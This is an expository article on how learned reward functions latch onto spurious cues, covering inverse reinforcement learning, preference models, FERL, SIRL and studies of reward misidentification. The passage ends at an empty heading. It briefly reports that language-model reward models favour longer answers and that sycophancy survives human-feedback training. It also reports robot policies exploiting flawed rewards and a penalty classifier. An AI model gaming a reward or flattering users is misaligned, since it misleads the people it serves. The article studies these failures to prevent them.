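# Human feature feedback and automatic invariance in reward learning

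## How a learned reward comes to rest on the wrong cue

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses what people do or choose to infer what a robot or AI system should aim for. The older approach is to write the aim by hand as a *reward function*, which scores states of the world or whole stretches of behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system's behaviour by trial and error to make the score as high as possible. Writing a good reward function is hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even pushing a peg into a hole using only camera images requires a complicated reward function. People can often show what they want, or pick the better of two attempts, even when they can't yet write it as a formula, so researchers fit the reward function to those demonstrations and choices instead.

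In training examples, what people want usually appears alongside other, incidental properties. If all the good examples share one of these properties, a reward function can score every one of them correctly by tracking it, and the error stays hidden until a case has the property without what people want, or the reverse.

### Features, demonstrations and comparisons

A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state or of a trajectory (a sequence of states, usually with the actions in between). The distance between a robot's hand and a laptop is a feature. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of features. Write φ(ξ) for the features of a trajectory ξ, each added up over its states, and w for the weights:

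R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

A positive weight rewards a feature, a negative weight penalises it and a zero weight leaves it out of the reward. Learning the reward means finding the weights, w. This linear form is old but still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies it to a robot arm that carries coffee, with features such as the distance to a laptop or a person and how upright the cup is.

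*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for w in demonstrations. In the version that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, a person follows trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the trajectories on offer, so that the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times likelier. Training adjusts w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The adjustment for each weight is simply the average amount of that feature in the demonstrations, minus the average amount the current model predicts. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing each route by 22 counts such as miles on each type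 of road and number of left turns. If the drivers used more interstate than the model predicted, the interstate weight went up. On trips held back from training, the model's likeliest route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

Training stops when the averages match. If the person's true reward is linear in the same features, the learned behaviour then earns as much of it as the demonstrations did, whatever the true weights are. So a learner can have the wrong weights and still do well, as long as nothing changes. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the true weights an ill-posed problem, since even a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), also says that infinitely many reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour. Much of this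 ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight never changes which behaviour is best. But Gleave and Toyer note that other rewards that fit the demonstrations make different behaviour optimal, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

Comparisons ask less of people. An annotator sees two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns a reward function into a prediction of that answer:

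P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to pairs of short movie clips and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. With a linear reward, the model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two feature lists. The same is true of demonstrations. If a demonstrator has just two trajectories to choose from, the maximum entropy formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

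### The red box and the blue box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that annotators give reasons with their choices. It illustrates the danger of learning the wrong cue with an example in which someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one.

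The arithmetic is worth doing. Score size as 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour as 1 for red and 0 for blue. The feature difference (size, colour) is then (1, 1) in every comparison, and the model gives the annotator's choice the probability σ(w_size + w_colour). The two weights appear only as a sum, so the data can fix only the sum. Suppose, to keep the numbers finite, that the annotator slips now and then and picks the large red box 88% of the time. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the best-fitting weights are any two numbers that add up to 2. Now show the robot a large blue box next to a small red one, a difference of (1, −1):

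| Weights (size, colour) | Training: large red over small blue | New scene: large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

All three rows fit the training data equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they wouldn't show how it is split between the weights. An annotator who never makes mistakes wouldn't reveal the split either, and the fit would then keep improving as the sum grew.

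Training ends with one particular pair of weights, and in this example the training procedure determines which pair. Gradient descent, the standard way of fitting such models, moves the weights in small steps in the direction that improves the fit. Here that direction is always (1, 1), so a learner that starts from zero ends up with equal weights, and its prediction for the new scene is 50/50. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves the general result for models of this type. If some set of weights gets every training example right, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which is, up to scale, the smallest set of weights (by Euclidean norm) that separates all the examples by a fixed amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens this to the minimum-norm solution in linear regression, because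 each is one particular solution among infinitely many that make no training errors.

The result of preferring small weights depends on the units of the features. Suppose the robot's sensors code colour twice as strongly as size, so that red counts as 2 and blue as 0. The training difference becomes (1, 2), and the minimum-norm weights are proportional to it. For a training score of 2 they are (0.4, 0.8), since 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2. In the new scene the difference is (1, −2), and the large blue box scores 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2 relative to the small red one. A robot that takes the higher-scoring box therefore takes the wrong one every time. If the sensors code colour k times as strongly as size, the relative score in the new scene is proportional to 1 − k², so the robot chooses wrongly when k is above 1 and correctly when k is below 1. The correct choice is luck, because the annotator's reasons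 don't enter the calculation in either case. The choice of algorithm also matters. The 2017 proof is specific to gradient descent, and according to the same paper, adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular alternative, change the outcome.

In this example, colour is a *correlated cue*, also called a spurious feature. It accompanies the preferred behaviour in training but is not why anyone prefers that behaviour.

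### Good test scores, bad behaviour

Unlike the two boxes, real training data usually include some examples in which the cues differ. Even with plenty of varied data, though, a learner can still fail to distinguish them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. They use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that has low error on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour once reinforcement learning optimises it.

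Tien and colleagues worked in simulation, where the true reward is known. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in *Itch Scratching* it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward, generated trajectories in which anywhere from none to all of its moves were random, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. The largest dataset included every pair of 324 trajectories, or 52,326 comparisons. The conditions were favorable, since the labels contained no mistakes and the inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. They then fitted a neural network to the comparisons, ran a million steps of reinforcement learning on it, and compared the resulting policy (the rule by which the robot picks its actions)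 with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success: learned-reward policy / true-reward policy | Score under the learned reward: learned-reward policy / true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good one, so the problem was not that reinforcement learning had failed to find the good behaviour.

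In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the gap between fingertip and target and on the torques at the joints, but the network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joints' turning speeds. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher turning speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning made the speed so high that, even with a small weight, it outweighed everything else in the learned reward. The strongly coded colour had the same effect, but here the optimiser produced the large value itself. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, which they call distractor features, a few at a time, performance improved almost linearly.

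In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between spoon and mouth shrinks as the distance shrinks. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and then behind it. A list of irrelevant features would not have caught this error, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter for feeding. The network had learned the wrong function of that feature, so removing distractors brought no improvement in this task.

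Tien and colleagues conclude that the failure persists at every dataset size. This is true of these tasks but slightly understates the benefit of more data in Feeding, where going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success from 5.7% to 60.3%. The same increase raised success only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Tien and colleagues also report an exception in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, where the reward learned from 7,140 or more comparisons was roughly in line with the true one. They attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly.

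Noise in the labels also made matters worse. Tien and colleagues simulated annotators who chose with some randomness, gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both options were poor, or gave the wrong answer one time in ten. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high but the behaviour got much worse, even with the randomly choosing annotator, who mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. This is a reason to worry about the usual practice of picking reward models by held-out accuracy.

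Missing information did even more damage. When the reward network for Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth and spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted view, so the robot could do the task without seeing the food. It was the *reward* that could not be learned without it. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the severity of the Feeding failure depends a good deal on the training set-up. Network size is one candidate, since Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case in which bigger networks steadily helped.)

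In the Itch Scratching task, more data, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a robot that scratched. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, some way from the last point of contact, without pressing too hard. The network received all the raw measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues supplied a ready-made feature indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

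### Why the test does not catch it

Held-out comparisons come from the same pool of trajectories as the training comparisons, but reinforcement learning searches beyond that pool for whatever scores highest. If the learned reward overrates some unfamiliar kind of behaviour, a good search will find it. The optimiser thus causes a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how often features occur or occur together.

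Tien and colleagues measured the shift by training a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those the final policy produced. They used the classifier to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not. The divergence does not always track failure. For example, removing the distractors from Feeding raised it slightly, to 7.0.

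A second measurement is more telling, I think it fair to say on its face, because it looks at the rewards directly.

EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the states in the training data, the Feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that reinforcement learning visited, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130), so a test on the training data would have favored the reward that was worse where the robot used it.

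Tien and colleagues tried two obvious repairs, and neither worked. They first penalised the policy for straying from the training data, but its behaviour got worse because it also learned to exploit the classifier used for the penalty. They then collected new comparisons during training, adding ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still behaved poorly. They present this second attempt as preliminary, and they did not choose the new comparisons to separate one cue from another.

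### What later work confirmed

All of this came from one group's simulations with synthetic labels, but others have since found the same failure elsewhere. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks around known false cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and is calm when it stops. If the training examples show agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and the learned reward may be high whenever the agent stands still, even away from the goal. Over five runs of one such task, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mainly to how often a run settled on the false goal.

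Hwang and colleagues tested the box example with simulated cubes whose colours they swapped after training. A plain Bradley-Terry model given numerical descriptions of the scene fell from 98% to 54% accuracy at judging which pick-up was better, close to the chance level that equal weights would produce. With camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually favoured the wrong cube. When the task was pushing rather than picking up, the model with numerical inputs fell only from 100% to 98.7%. A correlated cue in the data therefore does not guarantee failure, and the severity of any failure depends on the task and the form of the input.

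The problem also occurs in language models, where the learned reward scores written answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites findings that such reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful, and that sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, persists after training on human feedback. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes unstable judgements to reliance on unstable features.

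### The disagreement

Most of these researchers would accept that comparisons like those of the two boxes can't show whether size or colour mattered. They disagree about what extra information should settle the question, and who or what should supply it. Some ask people to teach the robot what "large" means, say that size was the reason for their choice, or answer a question about a large blue box and a small red one. This requires more of people than a bare choice, and Merker and colleagues stress that people can attend to only so much at once, which is part of why the original teaching had gaps. Others prefer to collect data under several conditions and let an algorithm keep the features whose link to good behaviour holds in all of them. This spares people the work but requires conditions in which colour and size don't always go together. Still others turn to a language model, which may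 already contain the common-sense knowledge that colour is irrelevant to storing toys, or edit the training data so that colour varies while size stays the same. Someone still has to decide to vary colour, and that decision would be wrong if the person wanted the red box because it was red.

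## The view that people should teach the concepts first

When a robot learns a reward from choices or demonstrations alone, it has to infer from the same data both which aspects of a scene matter and how much each one matters. Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan, Andi Peng and their co-workers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere argue that people should first teach the robot the *concepts* they care about (a concept is a feature as a person understands it), using input designed for that purpose, so that later demonstrations or comparisons only have to show how the concepts trade off.

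In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that training should explicitly aim to match the robot's representation of a task to the person's. Neither can use all of their raw sensory input directly. The person reduces what they see and hear to a *representation*, a summary of what matters for the task, such as how far a mug is from a laptop and whether it is upright. The robot's representation may be a list of features that an engineer wrote, an internal layer of a neural network, or simply the raw sensor readings, such as joint angles and camera images. When a person demonstrates a task or corrects the robot, they act on their own representation, but the robot interprets the action using a different one. If the two don't match, the robot can learn the wrong reward even from good teaching. Bobu and colleagues treat the person's representation as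 the one to match because the person ultimately judges whether the robot did well. They reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and found little work that pursued this aim directly.

### A formula for alignment

They call the problem *representation alignment* and set four requirements. The robot's representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task, so that it can express the person's true reward. It should leave out irrelevant aspects, since correlated cues get in through those. Teaching it should cost people little time and effort, and people should be able to understand the result. The formula scores a robot's representation φ_R against a person's representation φ_H:

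ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The sum runs over all sequences of states s, and o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of each. The matrix F translates the robot's representation into the person's, so the first term measures the error that remains under the best translation. The second term counts the dimensions of the robot's representation, and the designer picks λ to set the penalty for each one. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear maps to meet the requirement about effort, since a robot could need a great many labels to learn a complicated translation. They give understandability no term of its own because they expect it to take almost no extra work once the translation is easy.

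The red and blue boxes show how the formula works. Suppose the person's representation is size alone, with size and colour scored as before.

| Robot's representation | Translation error on the two training boxes | Translation error on all four possible boxes | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Size and colour | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When the sum includes all four boxes, the best prediction from colour alone is a size of ½ for red and 0 for blue, which gives squared errors of ¼, 1, ¼ and 0. Size alone has the highest score, −λ, compared with −2λ for size and colour together and −1.5 − λ for colour alone. When the sum includes only the large red box and the small blue box, size and colour tie.

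The formula picks the right representation because it includes boxes that nobody showed the robot and assumes φ_H is known. A robot in a kitchen has access to neither those boxes nor φ_H. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the formula, and it is best read as a statement of the target. The dimension penalty is also a crude proxy for irrelevance, since it penalizes relevant and irrelevant features equally. If λ is too high, the best-scoring representation leaves out things the person cares about.

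### Why not let the machine find the features

Unsupervised methods take less human effort because they learn the representation from recordings without asking people for input. They train a network on a substitute task, such as compressing and reconstructing an image or predicting what happens next, and keep the representation it learns. Many aim for a *disentangled* representation, in which each dimension follows one independent source of variation in the data. If size and colour each had their own dimension, a person would only need to pick the relevant one.

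Bobu and colleagues object that nothing in such training refers to people. A network that learns to redraw pictures of boxes will tend to keep colour, because a wrong colour makes most of the pixels wrong. The designer can choose a different substitute task, but then has to guess which task will preserve what users care about, which is another form of writing features by hand. Bobu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that when disentangled dimensions have matched human concepts, the match was mostly due to spurious correlations. They rely on earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

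Their own evidence is more mixed than that claim suggests. They re-plotted results for a simulated robot arm and found that the summary from an unsupervised network, a variational autoencoder, was about as well aligned as the raw input, or slightly worse. A summary shaped partly by people did better, but only with enough human input; with too little, it also scored low. In a simple grid world the unsupervised network did better, because the sources of variation were easier to separate. These results support a moderate version of the view, in which unsupervised features can match human ones in easy settings but are not guaranteed to.

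### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-developed method for teaching concepts first, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). In their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table and over a laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has, such as height above the table and tilt of the cup. A person sees the coffee pass over the laptop and pushes the arm aside.

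The robot first has to work out whether its known features can explain the push. Its model of the person is the maximum entropy formula with one addition, a number β that multiplies the reward. A high β means that the person's actions fit the reward closely, and a β near zero means that they look random. Bobu and colleagues reinterpret β as the robot's confidence in its own list of features. For a push, the version of the method that Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe estimates it as

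β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a_H‖² − ‖a*_H‖²)

where a_H is the push and a*_H is the most economical push that would have changed the known features in the same way. A firm sideways shove hardly alters height or tilt. If height and tilt were all the person cared about, most of the effort went to waste, so the difference is large and β̂ is small. Below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments, without much tuning) the robot stops and asks the person to teach it something new. A clumsy push also wastes effort, and Bobu and colleagues admit in their survey that it is hard to tell a missing feature from human error.

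The person teaches the new feature with *feature traces*. A trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature's value steadily decreases. To teach "being over the laptop", the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, then leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They don't have to rate any position numerically, which Bobu and colleagues consider an advantage because people are unreliable at giving such ratings.

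The robot turns each trace into ordered pairs, in which the earlier state should have the higher feature value. In a trace of 11 states, the first state forms a pair with each of the 10 later ones, the second with each of the remaining 9, and so on, which gives 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 pairs. In general, a trace of n + 1 states yields (n + 1)n/2 pairs, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, yields 465. The pairs are not independent, because the order is transitive. In the 11-state trace, the 10 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 45.

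A neural network φ takes a state and returns the value of the new feature. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to feature values instead of rewards and minimises

L_ord = − Σ log [ exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))) ]

over all pairs in which s comes before s′. A pair with equal values adds 0.69 to the loss. If the earlier state is higher by 1, the pair adds 0.31, and if it is lower by 1, the pair adds 1.31. A shaky hand that puts a few states in the wrong order therefore costs something but doesn't ruin the fit.

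The order of states within a trace doesn't determine how feature values compare across traces. The value could fall from 9 to 8 along one trace and from 2 to 0 along another. So the method also assumes that every trace starts where the feature is at its highest and ends where it is at its lowest. A second loss pulls the starting values of all traces together, and does the same for the end values. Ten traces of 11 states each give 550 ordered pairs within traces, but only 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends. Bobu and colleagues counter this imbalance by repeating each start and end pair five times and giving their loss ten times the weight. For features that don't fit the assumption, a teacher can say, for example, that a trace starts at only 50% of the feature's range.

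Finally the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that started it all. Let ξ be the path the robot had planned and ξ_H the path after the push, which the robot gets by smoothly bending the plan around it. With higher reward meaning better, as before, the update is

w ← w + α(φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ))

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose the new feature totals 6 along the planned path and 1 along the bent one, and α is 0.1. The weight moves from 0 to −0.5, so the robot now loses reward for passing over laptops. The implementation updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a lesson is the new one. It does this because earlier research found that people more easily correct one feature at a time.

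### What the experiments found

In tests on a real seven-jointed arm, Bobu and colleagues first had someone who knew the algorithm teach six features, using 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for each of the two hardest. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for distance from the laptop. A feature that penalises the space between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

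The next tests evaluated whole rewards. In the *online* setting, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant to the true reward, and lacked a third. The baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network, which received the same two features and the raw positions, and learned from demonstrations alone. FERL had up to ten feature traces, and the baseline had up to ten demonstrations. The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, so the baseline had data from more states. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and it improved with more traces, while the baseline showed no such trend.

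A robot arm can often take a decent path with an inaccurate reward, and FERL's advantage in behaviour was much smaller than its advantage in reward accuracy. Bobu and colleagues planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions and scored them under the true reward. FERL's paths were better by a statistically significant margin. But the published F statistics imply that, with the other factors in the analysis set aside, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variance in reward accuracy and only about 2.5% of the variance in path quality.

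The user study had 12 participants, 11 of them men, all aged 18 to 30 with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they worked in a simulator and dragged the arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature and seeing what they had done well and badly, each participant gave ten traces for each of three other features. The features learned from these traces had far lower errors than untrained networks. They did not differ significantly from expert-taught features (p = 0.096), but with so few participants this is weak evidence that the two are equal, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim that they are. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating.

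In 2022, Bobu and colleagues used the same participants' features in a harder test. In the *offline* setting, the robot starts with no features, and the person teaches it one, two or three before giving one, two or three demonstrations. The baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

| Setting | Who taught the features | Accuracy of the learned reward, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
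| Online, one feature missing | Expert, real arm | FERL better |
| Online, one feature missing | 12 novices, simulator | FERL better |
| Offline, all features taught | Expert, real arm | FERL better overall, though the baseline learned the one-feature reward given enough data |
| Offline, all features taught | 12 novices, simulator | No significant difference |

The baseline always had expert demonstrations on the real arm, which put the novices at a disadvantage, and Bobu and colleagues ask readers to treat the last result with caution. It still shows a limit of the approach, because a reward built entirely from imperfect features did not reliably beat learning everything at once, whereas adding one imperfect feature to a list of good ones helped. The two novice rows also come from the same 12 people, so they do not independently confirm each other.

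### Two features in one trace

A trace can contain a correlated cue. Suppose the person always lifts the arm a little while leading it away from the laptop. Let the new feature be a·n + b·l, where n is nearness to the laptop and l is lowness, and suppose each step reduces n and l by the same amount. Every ordered pair then implies only that a + b is positive. As with the boxes, more examples of the same kind would not help.

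The assumption about starting points can help if the teacher varies the right thing. If two traces both begin directly over the laptop but at different heights, their starting values have to match, so a·n + b·l₁ = a·n + b·l₂, which holds only if b = 0. Starting at several heights, as advised, therefore removes height from the feature, but the teacher has to think of varying it. Some scenes also limit what the teacher can vary, and FERRET, a later method that belongs with disambiguating queries, tests traces where two objects sit together.

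Bobu and colleagues ran into a related problem with the arm itself. Its full state takes 97 numbers, including joint angles, positions and orientations, and a single movement changes most of them. Networks trained on this description often learned accidental correlations. Even after a cut to 36 numbers, training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult", so the main experiments used one or the other. An automatic rule briefly tried each set of inputs and kept the one that better predicted held-out traces. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, and its wrong choices made the feature worse. When given only the nine coordinates that mattered, the network learned the fine structure of the feature between two objects, which it had missed when given 27 coordinates.

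Concept teaching thus moves the original difficulty from the reward to the features, each of which still has to be learned from many raw inputs. Learning a feature is easier because a feature trace concerns only that feature, while a demonstration reflects all of them at once, but the relevant inputs still have to be identified. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking the person or trying invariant risk minimization, and later methods have a language model mask the irrelevant inputs.

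### When the teacher cannot name the feature

To give a trace, a person has to know which feature the robot lacks. This is a fair assumption in the online setting, because the person has just corrected something and presumably knows what they were correcting. It is much less safe when someone teaches a reward from scratch and must think of every relevant feature beforehand. The user study didn't test whether people can identify the missing features themselves, because the experimenters told participants which features to teach and showed them pictures of each. Bobu and colleagues also mention features such as comfort, which a person may recognise but not know how to demonstrate.

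The failures that Tien and colleagues found support this view, but they also suggest that some concepts would be hard to teach. In their Itch Scratching task, adding a ready-made scratch feature sharply improved results, which is strong evidence for supplying concepts. However, that feature is either on or off, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find traces cumbersome for such discontinuous features. In the Feeding task, the learned reward favoured a spoon behind the patient's head. Traces leading away from the mouth in every direction would probably have prevented this, but only if the teacher had thought to move the spoon behind the head, where nobody would normally put it.

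In FERL, people also teach features one at a time, so the effort grows with the number of features. At ten traces each, three features take 30 traces before any demonstration, and a household would need many more than three. But the robot can reuse the features it learns. Once it has learned distance from a laptop, it can use that feature in every later task, both for people who want the cup kept away from the laptop and for people who don't mind.

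*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both objections. In its method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike, without having to name a feature or break their thinking into teachable parts. Someone who cares about paths staying low and clear of the laptop will pair two that do both, even if they look quite different on screen, and leave out a third that looks like one of them but crosses the laptop.

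Each answer trains a network φ that turns a trajectory into a short list of numbers. Write d(ξ, ξ′) for the squared distance between two such lists. If the person pairs ξ₁ with ξ₂ and leaves out ξ₃, the loss is

max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₂, ξ₁) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0)

where α is now a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the chosen pair is at distance 2, and the third trajectory is at distances 2.5 and 5 from them. The first part comes to 0.5, because 2.5 does not exceed 2 by the full margin, and the second part is zero. Training pulls the pair together and pushes the third away until both parts vanish. The robot then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward on top of φ from comparisons. It can do this again for each new person or situation, since the similarity questions are not about what anyone prefers.

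Similarity questions can separate correlated cues only if the cues don't always occur together in the examples. Given a large red box, a large blue one and a small red one, a person who cares about size pairs the two large boxes, and the learned representation starts to become less sensitive to colour. If every box is either large and red or small and blue, the person gives the same answer whether they go by size or by colour.

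Bobu and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm, with each arm trajectory represented by 2,037 numbers. A simulated person answered the questions according to four known features, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop. The learned representations matched those features more closely than representations from unsupervised training or from training on whole tasks, and the rewards built on them generalized better to new situations. When real people answered the questions through an online interface, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the interface, because robot trajectories are hard to compare on a screen.

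Some participants also struggled to weigh the features against each other, and a better interface would not fully solve this problem. For example, one path might be low and clear of the laptop, a second low but crossing the laptop, and a third high and clear of it. The first path is like the second in height and like the third in avoiding the laptop. Whether the second or the third is more similar to the first depends on whether the person cares more about height or about the laptop. The answers may therefore contain some of the preferences that the method was meant to leave for later, as Bobu and colleagues accept.

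### From object positions to raw sensors

FERL worked from a few dozen numbers that gave the exact positions of the arm and the objects. A robot in a home has cameras and depth sensors, which produce clouds of thousands of points, and learning a concept directly from such data takes thousands of labels. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a method called Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, which uses a simulator.

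A simulator has the exact position, orientation and outline of every object. A small network learns a concept, such as "near", from these measurements and a person's answers to relatively few questions about simulated scenes. The small network then labels 80,000 random scenes instead of the person. For each scene, the simulator also produces the point cloud that a camera would have seen, and a second, larger network learns the concept from the point clouds and the labels. The real robot uses only the second network, so it doesn't need the exact measurements.

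The person can arrange scenes that show the concept, or answer yes or no to scenes the robot proposes. Random proposals are inefficient for a concept like "above", because two objects dropped at random are rarely one above the other. The robot also proposes scenes for which the small network's prediction is uncertain, and slight variations on scenes that received the rarer answer. It can also ask about the concept itself, with questions such as "Does the size of the objects matter?" If the answer is no, the robot removes the objects' outlines from the small network's input, so a correlation between size and nearness can't mislead the network.

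In tests on nine spatial concepts, including "above", "near" and "upright", the method did better than a network trained directly on point clouds with the same kind of human answers. Bobu and colleagues also used the learned concepts to plan the movements of a real arm. The random scenes also break up many accidental correlations between objects, positions and camera angles. But the second network learns any errors the small one makes. If a person's few examples of "near" all involved small objects, and nobody asked about size, the small network could treat size as part of the concept and get many of the 80,000 labels wrong.

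### The weights still have to come from somewhere

Even perfectly taught concepts don't determine the reward. Suppose a person has taught the robot "large" and "red" without error in earlier tasks. If the person then chooses large red boxes over small blue ones, those choices still determine only the sum of the weights on the two concepts.

Teaching concepts first protects against false cues that nobody has taught, because the robot has no features for them. In the coffee example, a preference for curved paths might explain a demonstration just as well as a preference for protecting the laptop, but a robot without a feature for curvature cannot learn to reward it. This protection weakens as the robot learns more features. Reusing features from earlier tasks keeps the amount of teaching manageable, but it also means that more features could explain the demonstrations in each new task.

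FERL's experiments included an irrelevant feature, the tilt of the cup, but this was a mild test. Each correction changes only one weight, so tilt could gain weight only if some correction changed the cup's tilt more than it changed any other feature. Learning from demonstrations, as in the offline setting, changes all the weights together, but in that setting the robot had been taught only relevant features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that including irrelevant features can lead to spurious correlations, and they point to selecting the relevant features for each task as a remedy.

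## The view that people should say which features mattered

A robot that has been taught several features well still has to learn which of them matter for the task, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. An annotator who picks the large red box can add a *rationale*, a short reason in words such as "because it is large", or a *relevance label*, a statement that a given feature does or does not matter. Supporters say these remarks take little effort and provide information that choices alone leave out.

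### What a choice leaves out

Hwang and colleagues argue that feedback about features can carry more information than a choice between two trajectories. Such a choice has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It often carries less, because after an annotator has picked the large red box nine times, the tenth answer is easy to predict. Naming one feature out of seven can carry up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and marking each of the seven as relevant or irrelevant can carry up to seven bits.

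The kind of information a label adds matters more than the number of bits. Any number of choices between a large red box and a small blue one fixes only the sum, w_size + w_colour = 2. The label "colour is irrelevant" adds a second equation, w_colour = 0, so w_size must be 2. The robot then predicts that the annotator will choose a large blue box over a small red one 88% of the time, however strongly its sensors code colour.

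The label "size matters" rules out fewer weights. It excludes (0, 2) but leaves (1, 1) and every other mixture. People naturally mention what matters and rarely list what doesn't, so each method needs some rule for inferring the irrelevant features from the ones people mention.

### Asking why after each comparison

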